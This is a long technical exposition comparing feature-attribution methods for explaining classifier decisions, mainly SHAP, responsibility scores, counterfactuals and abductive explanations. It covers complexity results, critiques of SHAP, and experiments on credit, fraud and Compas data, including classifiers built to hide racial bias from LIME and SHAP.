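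| Other features already revealed | High debt | Missed payment | Many inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/24 | 1/24 | 1/24 |
| one | 4/24 | 1/24 | 1/24 |
| both | 4/24 | 0 | 0 |

The COUNTER scores are 1/2, 0 and 0. Dividing them by the number of features, n = 3, gives the last row. Bertossi and colleagues prove that the last level always equals COUNTER divided by n. At that level, the only set S is the one containing every feature except F, and its weight is (n − 1)!/n! = 1/n. Revealing F changes the expected label from the average with F redrawn to L(e\*), and this difference is COUNTER.

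Every other level also has a total weight of 1/n, because the number of sets at a level exactly offsets the weight of each set. With 23 features, as in the FICO data, COUNTER therefore accounts for only one of 23 equally weighted levels. RESP equals COUNTER whenever COUNTER is not zero, so for most features RESP and the Shapley value share only this level. The other levels compare the customer with people who differ from her in several features.

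### What each score can tell the customer

SHAP scores, unlike responsibility scores, add up to a fixed total, so each can be read as a share of that total. The bank could tell the customer that her debt accounts for 11/15 of the difference between her result and the average.

SHAP scores can also be negative. The man with high debt, a missed payment and few inquiries gets scores of 5/12, 7/24 and −1/12 respectively. The negative score shows that few inquiries count in his favour. RESP gives few inquiries a score of 0, the same as a postcode the bank ignores. A refused applicant can't have a negative RESP score, because the label is already 1, the maximum. Bertossi and colleagues saw negative SHAP scores in their experiments and mention them as a sign that SHAP has no causal meaning, but the man might find his negative score useful.

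Both scores depend on the population, SHAP more than RESP. The table uses the ten earlier applicants from the section on RESP. The bank refused only the two who had all three marks.

| Score | Distribution | High debt | Missed payment | Many inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESP | product | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| RESP | empirical | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | product | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| SHAP | empirical | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

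Under the empirical distribution, the debt has the lowest SHAP score. The bank refused two of the three applicants with a missed payment but only two of the four with high debt, so a missed payment predicts refusal better than high debt does in these records.

Correlations can give a nonzero SHAP score to a feature that the classifier never uses. Suppose a bank looks only at debt, half of its applicants have high debt, and in its records these are exactly the people who live in one district. An analyst can then predict the label equally well from the district or the debt, and each scores 1/4 under the empirical distribution. RESP gives the district 0 under either distribution, because redrawing its value never changes the label.

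SHAP also doesn't necessarily identify the easiest way to reverse a decision. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to anyone who has both marks in at least one of the pairs 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 2–5, 3–6 and 4–7. An applicant has all seven marks, and each mark occurs independently in 20% of the population. The smallest change that gets her the loan is to remove marks 2, 3 and 4, but mark 1 has the highest SHAP score.

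| Marks | SHAP | x-Resp | RESP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 1/4 | 0.20 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.14 | 1/3 | 0.27 |

Mark 1 ranks first under SHAP because it belongs to three pairs. If the applicant removes it first, she must still remove three more marks.

### Agreement on real data

In their 2020 study, Bertossi and colleagues compared RESP and SHAP on the 1,020 high-risk FICO customers. They also included a white-box explanation that Chen, Rudin and colleagues designed for the FICO classifier. It picks the two groups of features with the highest weighted risk, then up to two of the highest-scoring features in each.

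The researchers compared each method's top four features with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. It is 0.14 for two sets of four that share one feature and 0.33 for two that share two. The averages were:

- 0.276 for the FICO explanation and RESP;
- 0.213 for the FICO explanation and SHAP;
- 0.263 for RESP and SHAP.

Two random sets of four features out of 23 would have an average coefficient of about 0.11, so all three pairs agree more than chance would produce, but not much. The FICO explanation shared at least one feature with RESP for 86.8% of the customers and with SHAP for 88.5%. Most of the customers whose FICO and RESP explanations shared no features were among the 101 without a RESP explanation. If the researchers counted these 101 as zero, the average coefficient for the other customers was about 0.31.

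RESP and the FICO explanation differ most clearly on the external risk estimate, which was the second most common top feature under RESP but never came first in the FICO explanation. Bertossi and colleagues examined a customer whose label reverses when this estimate rises from 61 to 81. The estimate had the highest feature score of the 23 features, at 2.99, but the FICO explanation ranks groups before features, and the late-payment group had a higher weighted risk. The explanation therefore put two late-payment features first, although changing either one alone would not have reversed the label. The published weights imply that raising the estimate to 81 cuts the customer's overall risk from 0.61 to about 0.37. The FICO explanation uses only the customer's current values, so it can't reflect how much better another value would be.

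SHAP differed from RESP and the FICO explanation mainly on the months since the latest credit inquiry, which was the most common top feature for both of them but never for SHAP. Bertossi and colleagues found that the two labels were fairly evenly split at each value of this feature, so revealing it first changes almost nothing. At the higher levels, few or no other records match the customer on all the features already revealed, and revealing one more has no effect. They also say that SHAP gives most of its weight to the first and last levels, but all levels have equal weight. Their main explanation doesn't need this claim, and they are probably right that the low score is an artifact of the empirical distribution.

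The study therefore can't show how much the two methods disagree. It used the product distribution for RESP and the empirical one for SHAP, and the ten loan records show that switching the distribution can reverse a ranking even if the method stays the same. A fair comparison would use the same distribution for both methods.

The study does not establish which score is better. The FICO explanation agrees slightly more with RESP than with SHAP, but it is an imperfect standard, as the external risk estimate shows. Bertossi and colleagues also favour RESP because its top features varied the most, and they hold that customers should get individual explanations. However, a score that picked features at random would produce even more varied top features.

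On the card-fraud data, with 500 buckets per feature, RESP and SHAP shared one or two of their top four features for 84% of the transactions and none for 10.5%, according to the appendix. The main text says they shared at least two for 85%, but the average Jaccard coefficient would then be at least 0.28, not the reported 0.22. RESP's top feature was among SHAP's top four for 75.4% of the transactions, and SHAP's top feature was among RESP's top four for 67.4%.

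Approximation adds further disagreement. KernelSHAP estimates SHAP scores from a simple model of the classifier's behaviour around one entity. On the FICO data it took 0.78 seconds per customer instead of the 19.8 seconds needed for the exact calculation, but the average Jaccard coefficient between its results and the exact ones was only 0.44. Since two versions of SHAP differ this much, the overlap of 0.263 between RESP and SHAP looks less striking.

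### The cost of exact SHAP scores

Exact SHAP scores can be harder to compute than responsibility scores because they require averages over the whole population. The relevant complexity class is #P, which contains problems that involve counting solutions rather than just deciding whether one exists. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P.

The fixed total explains why SHAP is hard to compute. Take the earlier bank with the pairs 1–2, 1–3, 1–4 and 5–6, and an applicant with all six marks. If every combination of marks is equally common, her SHAP scores add up to 1 minus the average label. This total is 27/64, so the bank would accept 37 of the 64 possible applicants. Anyone who can compute the scores can therefore count the accepted applicants, which is #P-hard for such banks in general. Bertossi and colleagues use the same argument to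 prove that SHAP is #P-hard under the product distribution for a very simple kind of formula that requires at least one 1 in each of several pairs of features.

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) also proves the converse, that under the product distribution, an analyst who can quickly compute a model's average output can quickly compute its SHAP scores. She calculates the average for as many altered populations as the model has features, then solves a set of linear equations. SHAP is therefore tractable for linear regression, decision trees and random forests that average their trees' outputs. It is #P-hard for logistic regression and for neural networks with sigmoid units, if these models return probabilities.

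Computing SHAP scores is still #P-hard under the empirical distribution, which contains only the records in the data. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove this even for a model that returns the value of one feature. The algorithm that Bertossi and colleagues used in 2020 stops enlarging a set of features once all matching records have the same label, which made exact scores feasible for 30 features. It tends to stop earlier when feature values are divided into finer buckets. On the fraud data, SHAP took 17 minutes with 8,000 buckets per feature and more than 16 hours with 500. With 100 buckets, the researchers gave up after 24 hours. RESP takes longer with more buckets.

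Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, prove that computing SHAP takes polynomial time under the product distribution for deterministic and decomposable circuits. A circuit is decomposable if the inputs of each AND gate depend on separate features, and deterministic if no two inputs of an OR gate can be true together. Free binary decision diagrams can be written in this form. For these diagrams, finding the top x-Resp is also fast, but deciding whether a given feature has any responsibility is NP-complete. Neither score is always faster to compute. For logistic regression, SHAP on the model's probabilities is #P-hard, but an analyst who can see the weights can sort them to find the top x-Resp of a thresholded label.

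*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) extends the fast cases to some distributions with dependent features. It covers two variants of SHAP, one that replaces unrevealed features with fixed reference values and one that draws them independently of the revealed ones. For decision trees and linear regression, both can be computed in polynomial time even if the features follow a hidden Markov model, in which each feature depends on an unseen state that changes from one feature to the next.

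Bertossi notes that with a black box, both SHAP and RESP are generally intractable, but SHAP is easier to estimate by sampling. Under the product distribution, an analyst can put the features in a random order, fill in the unrevealed ones at random, and run the classifier twice, once with F's actual value and once with a redrawn one. Averaging the difference in output over 73,778 such pairs of runs gives a score within 0.01 of the true value with 95% probability, however many features there are. Sampling can't give such a guarantee for x-Resp.

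An error of 0.01 matters if the scores are tiny or close together. Arenas and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can approximate SHAP to within any chosen percentage, even for a bank that refuses applicants who have certain pairs of marks. They also show that, for a slightly larger class of formulas, no fast method can determine which of two features has the higher score.

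### Can SHAP scores mislead?

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that even exact SHAP scores can misrepresent which features matter. They test the scores against relevancy, where a feature is relevant if and only if its x-Resp is above 0. They expect a feature's SHAP score to be 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

One of their examples works for loans. Suppose a bank refuses existing customers who have missed a payment and new customers who have many inquiries:

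L = (a AND b) OR (c AND NOT a)

Suppose an existing customer with a missed payment and many inquiries is refused a loan. If all combinations of feature values are equally common, her SHAP scores are 0 for being an existing customer, 3/8 for the missed payment and 1/8 for the inquiries. Yet being an existing customer is relevant, with an x-Resp of 1/2, because she would get the loan if she were a new customer with few inquiries. Its SHAP score is 0 because knowing that she is an existing customer raises the expected label when only the missed payment is already known, and lowers it by the same amount when only the inquiries are already known.

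*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* gives a more extreme example with three features and the classes 0, 1, 4 and 7. If the first feature keeps its actual value, the class is always 1. If it changes, the class is 0, 4 or 7, depending on the other two features. The first feature alone therefore determines whether the class stays the same, but its SHAP score is 0, while the two irrelevant features get 0.083 and −0.5. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can also outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no classifiers with any number of features. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that an irrelevant feature can have the largest absolute score.

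*Towards Rigorous Explainability* quotes a published defence of SHAP, which is that researchers have used it in important discoveries and had cited the 2017 paper more than 34,000 times by May 2025. The critics rightly answer that popularity can't establish rigour. A stronger defence is that SHAP measures how information about a feature changes the expected label, not whether the feature is a reason for the decision. The man with few inquiries gets −1/12 for them, although they are irrelevant to his refusal. That score correctly describes the change in his expected label and misleads him only if he takes it as a reason for the decision. The 0 for the existing customer is harder to defend, because she would naturally conclude that her status made no difference.

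Like SHAP, RESP can give an irrelevant feature a nonzero score. The woman with high debt, a guarantor and a short credit history was refused only because of her debt, so her short history is irrelevant. SHAP gives it 1/24, and RESP gives it 1/6 because it uses the simple definition of a contingency set. If only 10% of applicants have low debt and 90% have a long credit history, RESP gives her debt 0.1 and her short history 0.3, so the irrelevant feature ranks first. x-Resp gives irrelevant features a score of zero because it counts only minimal change sets.

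### Repairs to SHAP

The critics now attribute the flaws solely to the choice of the function v, not to the Shapley formula (*The Explanation Game*, 2025). *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) describes a simple repair, which replaces the classifier's output with 1 if the class is the same as the entity's and 0 otherwise. The first feature then gets the whole score in the example with classes 0, 1, 4 and 7. But the repair doesn't help with yes-or-no decisions, because the new output is identical to the label for a refused applicant and only reverses the signs of the scores for an accepted one.

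A more thorough repair sets v(S) to 1 if the values in S guarantee the label and to 0 otherwise. The table compares the resulting "corrected SHAP" scores with the others. Each cell lists the scores of a, b and c, assuming all combinations of their values are equally common.

| The bank refuses if | Entity | x-Resp | RESP | SHAP | Corrected SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a AND (b OR c) | (1, 1, 1) | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 11/24, 1/12, 1/12 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
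| a AND (b OR c) | (1, 1, 0) | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 5/12, 7/24, −1/12 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| a OR (c AND NOT b) | (1, 1, 1) | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2, 0, 1/6 | 5/12, −1/12, 1/24 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (a AND b) OR (c AND NOT a) | (1, 1, 1) | 1/2, 1, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0, 3/8, 1/8 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |

Corrected scores are above 0 for exactly the same features as x-Resp, always add up to 1, and don't depend on how common each value is. However, the features in the smallest change don't always get the highest scores. For the applicant with seven marks, mark 1 gets 0.21 and marks 2, 3 and 4 get 0.17 each, although removing those three is the smallest change that gets the applicant the loan.

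The correction can also make the scores harder to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva had already pointed out that any score that is 0 exactly for irrelevant features would reveal which features are relevant. Deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete for deterministic and decomposable circuits, so the fast algorithms for ordinary SHAP can't carry over to such a score unless P = NP. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) likewise expects repaired scores to be at least as hard to compute as the originals. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) nevertheless advises against the existing definition, because nobody can tell in advance when it will mislead.

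The nuSHAP tool estimates the corrected scores by sampling orders of the features. For complex models, it uses only a sample of inputs, which may be the training data, to check whether a set of values guarantees the label. This brings back the problem of missing combinations. Among the ten loan records, any two of the customer's three marks guarantee a refusal, so each mark would get 1/3 and her debt would no longer stand out.

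*Towards Rigorous Explainability* compares the top five features from nuSHAP and the SHAP tool on 11 datasets, scoring their overlap from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical rankings). The average overlap ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers. The paper concludes that there is essentially no correlation between the tools, which is too strong for the iris data but fair for most of the larger datasets. The SHAP tool's approximation errors may account for some of the difference. In an earlier test by Huang and Marques-Silva, the tool ranked all features in the same order as the exact SHAP scores for only 113 of 3,200 entities.

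## Responsibility, nearest counterfactuals and logical explanations

Responsibility and SHAP both score each feature. A bank can also explain a refusal by showing the customer an altered application that it would have accepted, or by naming a set of entries that was enough for the refusal. Both of these explanations rest on the same hypothetical changes as responsibility, and a complete list of either kind is enough to compute the x-Resp scores.

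### One altered application

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations explain automated decisions with counterfactuals. For example, a bank could tell a customer that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000 a year, and that it would have offered her one if she had earned £45,000. Ideally, the altered entity is the one closest to the original among those with the desired label. To measure closeness, they suggest

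d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where the sum covers all features and MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how much it usually varies. They search for the nearest entity with an optimiser that normally trains neural networks and needs gradients, so this search takes more than black-box access. The box stays closed only to the customer.

The nearest counterfactual depends heavily on the distance function. One of their neural networks predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. For one Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, they asked what changes would have given her an average prediction. Ordinary squared distance produced a counterfactual in which she was white, with a grade average of 5.3 and an exam score of 28.9. The formula above produced one in which she was white, with an exam score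 of 33.5 and the same grades.

In the loan example, L = a AND (b OR c) and the customer has all three marks. If every change counts equally, the nearest counterfactual lowers her debt. If lowering the debt counts three times as much as removing either of the other marks, the nearest counterfactual removes the missed payment and the inquiries. With yes-or-no features, the changes in a nearest counterfactual always form a minimal change set, because undoing an unnecessary change would bring the entity closer to the original. The distance only determines which minimal change set the customer sees, whereas x-Resp takes all of them into account.

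The counterfactual gives the customer one complete way to get the loan, including the new values. She might wrongly conclude that her missed payment made no difference. The scores of 1, 1/2 and 1/2 would correct this, but she couldn't tell from them which marks to remove together, or what income would be high enough if income were a feature.

Wachter and colleagues similarly point out that a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. An exact x-Resp of 0 does show that race was irrelevant to that particular decision, because it means that race belongs to no minimal change set. A 0 from a search with a size limit doesn't show this, because race may belong to a minimal change set larger than the limit.

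Neither a counterfactual nor a score shows whether the customer could make the change. Knowing how the features affect one another helps only partly. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 23-year-old man who wanted to borrow for 45 months and was turned down by a credit model. When the researchers treated his features as independent, their program's suggestions included a highly skilled job, a 30-month loan, and being 65 and owning a home. When they added an assumed causal model, the suggestion requiring the smallest change was to be 24, which he could do by waiting, but the new list also included being a woman. They had set the required success rate at zero for this example, so even the feasible suggestions might not have worked.

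### Why, and why not

The customer's minimal change sets, {a} and {b, c}, are her contrastive explanations, which answer the question "why not a loan?" Her abductive explanations, {a, b} and {a, c}, answer "why a refusal?", because the values in either set guarantee the refusal whatever the third value is.

Each list determines the other. A set that shares a feature with each of {a} and {b, c} must contain a and either b or c, so the smallest such sets are {a, b} and {a, c}. In the other direction, a set that shares a feature with each of {a, b} and {a, c} must contain either a or both b and c, which gives {a} and {b, c} again.

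*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* proves that this duality always holds. Each kind of explanation consists of the minimal sets that share a feature with every explanation of the other kind. The values in a set S guarantee the label exactly when no change confined to the other features can reverse it, so every change set must include a feature from S. It is enough to check the minimal change sets, and the minimal sets S that pass this check are the abductive explanations. Similarly, freeing the features in a set C can reverse the label exactly when the remaining values don't guarantee it, which means that C shares a feature with every abductive explanation.

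A feature therefore has an x-Resp of 1 exactly when it is in every abductive explanation, as the debt is here. If {a} is a change set, every abductive explanation must share a feature with it, and that feature can only be a. For classifiers with more than two classes, the duality covers only why the label wasn't something else, not why it wasn't one particular alternative.

The list of abductive explanations can be much longer than the list of contrastive ones. Suppose a bank groups 20 possible marks against an applicant into ten pairs and refuses anyone with at least one mark from every pair. An applicant with all 20 marks has ten contrastive explanations, one for each pair, but 1,024 abductive explanations, because each takes one mark from every pair. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) points out that even for decision trees, abductive explanations are not quick to list,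 although contrastive ones are.

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* also counts how many explanations real decisions have. The researchers trained ensembles of decision trees on six datasets and listed every abductive and contrastive explanation for each record. The average number of abductive explanations ranged from 1.8 for the Lending data to 59 for German credit applicants, who also averaged 67 contrastive explanations. Contrastive explanations were usually shorter, averaging between 1.4 and 3.6 features. The paper reports an average running time of at most a couple of seconds per record, but its totals work out to about 17 seconds per German applicant.

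Another experiment used a classifier that distinguished real images of handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For one real image of a 6, changing a single pixel near the edge was often enough to reverse the label. The generated images had a few stray grey pixels at their edges, and the classifier had learned to detect them. Across 100 images, the smallest contrastive explanations shared 40% of their pixels with an equally large set of top SHAP pixels. Two random sets of that size would share about 8%.

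### Faulty gates and unwelcome labels

The duality comes from research on finding faults in machines, which Raymond Reiter formalized in logic in 1987. Bertossi uses a small circuit to connect this work to responsibility in his 2026 paper. An AND gate receives the inputs 1 and 0 and passes its output to an OR gate, whose other input is 1. The circuit should output 1 but outputs 0.

In a weak fault model, an engineer knows how each gate behaves when it works and assumes nothing about how it behaves when broken. A diagnosis is a set of gates that could explain the output if they, and no others, were faulty. The OR gate alone is a diagnosis, and so are both gates together. The AND gate alone is not, because a working OR gate with an input of 1 must output 1. The OR gate is therefore the only minimal diagnosis.

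To apply responsibility, Bertossi gives each gate a feature whose value is the assumption that the gate works. Changing that value means declaring the gate faulty. The outcome to be explained is the contradiction between these assumptions and the observed output. He shows that a gate is an actual cause with a minimal contingency set Γ exactly when Γ and the gate together form a minimal diagnosis. The OR gate has responsibility 1. The AND gate has responsibility 0 because its only possible nonempty contingency set contains just the OR gate, and declaring the OR gate faulty already removes the contradiction.

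This works because declaring more gates faulty never rules out a diagnosis. The same assumption about supersets makes the different definitions of a cause agree.

Bertossi then uses diagnosis to explain a classifier. The analyst treats the opposite label as the expected output and looks for "faulty" input values, where a fault flips the value. Because this model specifies what a fault does, it is no longer weak, and the result about contingency sets can fail. For the woman with high debt, a guarantor and a short credit history, the debt is the only minimal diagnosis. Her short history is in no minimal diagnosis, yet it has a contingency set under the simple definition. The result still holds for x-Resp, which takes its contingency sets from minimal change sets.

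If a faulty input could instead have any value, the model would be weak again and the minimal diagnoses would be the contrastive explanations. The abductive explanations would correspond to the minimal conflicts in Reiter's theory, which are minimal sets of components that can't all be working. The customer's debt and missed payment are such a conflict, since the bank can't grant the loan unless at least one of these entries changes.

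### Turning sets back into scores

A German credit applicant with 59 abductive explanations can hardly read them all. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, therefore combine them into one score per feature. Their responsibility index is

1 / (size of the smallest abductive explanation that contains the feature)

or 0 if there is none. It is like the sufficient responsibility of a pixel, except that the label must survive every possible value of the other features, not just one masking value.

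They compare it with two older measures of voting power. The Holler-Packel index counts the abductive explanations that contain the feature. The Deegan-Packel index also counts them, but an explanation with two features adds 1/2, one with three adds 1/3, and so on. In their own example, a bank lends to anyone over 20 who is borrowing for education, and also to anyone with a credit score above 700 or a balance above 50,000. An applicant who meets all these conditions has three abductive explanations: age with purpose, credit score alone, and balance alone. The table lists his scores below those of the customer with three marks.

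| Feature | Responsibility index | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel | x-Resp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Missed payment | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Many inquiries | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Age | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Purpose | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Credit score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Balance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

The responsibility index gives the customer's debt the same score as her other marks, and x-Resp likewise gives the applicant's credit score and age the same score. He would lose the loan only if his good credit score, his high balance, and either his age or the loan's purpose changed, so every minimal change set has three features.

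Biradar and colleagues prove that their index is the only one with five properties:

- **Minimum size monotonicity.** A feature's score depends only on the size of its smallest explanation and never rises as that size grows.
- **Unit efficiency.** A feature that guarantees the label by itself scores 1.
- **Contraction.** If an analyst merges several relevant features into one, the merged feature scores no more than their scores added together. The two are equal if the merged features are a smallest explanation for each of their members.
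- **Symmetry.** The order in which the features are listed makes no difference.
- **Null feature.** A feature in no abductive explanation scores 0.

These properties don't show that the index is better than x-Resp, because *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* had already proved the same result for any rule that marks sets of features as successful or not, provided that adding features to a successful set never makes it fail. Counting a set as successful when its values guarantee the label gives the responsibility index, while counting it as successful when changes within it can reverse the label gives x-Resp. The analyst still has to decide whether to ask what guarantees the label or what can reverse it.

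Scores of this kind can't always add up to 1. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with mark b. For an applicant with marks b and c, b must get the whole score. If the bank now refuses anyone with b or c, the two marks must share the score equally, so b drops to 1/2 even though the only abductive explanation containing it is still {b}. Biradar and colleagues prove in general that no index can add up to 1, satisfy symmetry and the null-feature rule, and give each feature a score that depends only on the explanations containing it and never falls when it gains more of them. The corrected SHAP scores add up to 1, so they must break the last condition.

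### A classifier that hides its bias

Biradar and colleagues tested their indices on classifiers built to deceive LIME and SHAP. For tabular data, LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's results on many randomly altered versions of an input, giving the most weight to those closest to the original. It uses each feature's coefficient as the measure of its importance.

Many of the altered inputs don't look like real records, which makes it possible to cheat. If an input looks real, the deceptive classifier decides by race alone. Otherwise, it uses two harmless made-up features. The researchers ran this on the Compas dataset, which has records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The table shows how often each method gave the top rank to race and to the first of the two harmless features. Ties count for both.

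| Classifier built to deceive | Method | Race first | Harmless feature first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | LIME | 0% | 49% |
| LIME | Responsibility index | 92% | 60% |
| LIME | Holler-Packel index | 85% | 16% |
| SHAP | SHAP | 42% | 25% |
| SHAP | Responsibility index | 95% | 61% |
| SHAP | Holler-Packel index | 87% | 15% |

All the indices detected the use of race far more often than LIME or SHAP did. However, the responsibility index tied race with a harmless feature for at least half of the defendants, so an auditor would often have seen both at the top. Counting explanations separated the two features better. The indices had an advantage over LIME and SHAP because the researchers calculated them from a complete list of abductive explanations, which requires access to the whole model, whereas LIME and SHAP only ran it.

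### Testing LIME and SHAP for necessity and sufficiency

Analysts can use *necessity* and *sufficiency* to test an attribution score on ordinary classifiers. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* derives both from actual causation. A feature value's necessity is the probability that it is a cause of the label, given that both are present. Its sufficiency is the probability that the label stays the same when the analyst fixes that value and lets the other features vary.

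The researchers measured necessity and sufficiency with programs that search for counterfactuals. For necessity, they let a program change only the feature in question and recorded the share of requested counterfactuals it found. For sufficiency, they let it change everything except that feature and recorded how much the success rate fell. They used DiCE, which returns several varied counterfactuals, and a version of Wachter and colleagues' method on 200 test inputs from each of three datasets.

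For the 20-feature German credit data, none of the top three features from LIME or SHAP had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three almost always produced a counterfactual. Sufficiency was close to 0 for the German data and for a dataset on adult incomes. In the LendingClub loan data, the dominant feature was a grade that the lender assigns to each loan. LIME ranked it first for 98% of inputs and SHAP for 73%. Changing it alone nearly always produced one counterfactual, but its sufficiency was below 20% with DiCE.

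These results are less damaging to LIME and SHAP than they appear. The definition of necessity allows contingency sets, but the measurement is a but-for test, so the customer's missed payment would score 0. The programs also had to find up to eight different counterfactuals per input. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so when eight were required, its necessity could be at most 1/8 even if changing it always reversed the label. Unsurprisingly, 17 features together can also have more effect than one.

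The sufficiency measure is just as strict. If each mark applies to half of all applicants, fixing the customer's high debt preserves the refusal with probability 3/4. But a program can keep her debt fixed and remove her other two marks, so the measured sufficiency is 0. A value near 0 means only that a counterexample exists, and the feature may still preserve the label in most cases.

The researchers also turned counterfactuals into scores by counting how often each feature changes. With DiCE, the two highest-scoring features in the German data were usually ones that LIME ranked 13th and 18th. These counts depend on which counterfactuals the program returns. If it returned the customer's two minimal changes, {a} and {b, c}, each mark would appear in one of the two and score 1/2, whereas x-Resp gives a, the debt, a score of 1. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions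 and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that scores based on these counts are equivalent to ones based on Shapley values under certain conditions on the counterfactuals.

Watson and colleagues define necessity differently, as the share of cases with the same label that an explanation covers. In the loan example, high debt covers every refusal. A missed payment covers two of the three kinds of refused applicant, so its necessity is 2/3, whereas the but-for test gives 0. Their program, LENS, searches for minimal sets of features whose sufficiency reaches a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, {a} is enough to explain the customer's refusal. At a threshold of 1, the explanation would have to be {a, b} or {a, c}, which are the abductive explanations.

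They compared LENS's best sets with equally large sets of top SHAP features for 50 German credit applicants and 25 emails. LENS's sets were more sufficient at every size from one to nine features, as expected, since LENS selects sets for sufficiency and SHAP does not. In another test on 100 German applicants, they set a threshold of 0.9 for LENS and for Anchors, a tool that searches for rules sufficient to preserve a label. Anchors missed the threshold for 14 applicants and LENS for none. Anchors' default setting permits misses about 10% of the time, so 14 failures are not far from what that setting allows.

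LENS checks every subset of the features, which limits it to small inputs. For the emails, Watson and colleagues reduced each message to ten parts, such as the sender's address and the subject line. They regard this as an advantage because people struggle to follow explanations with many parts.
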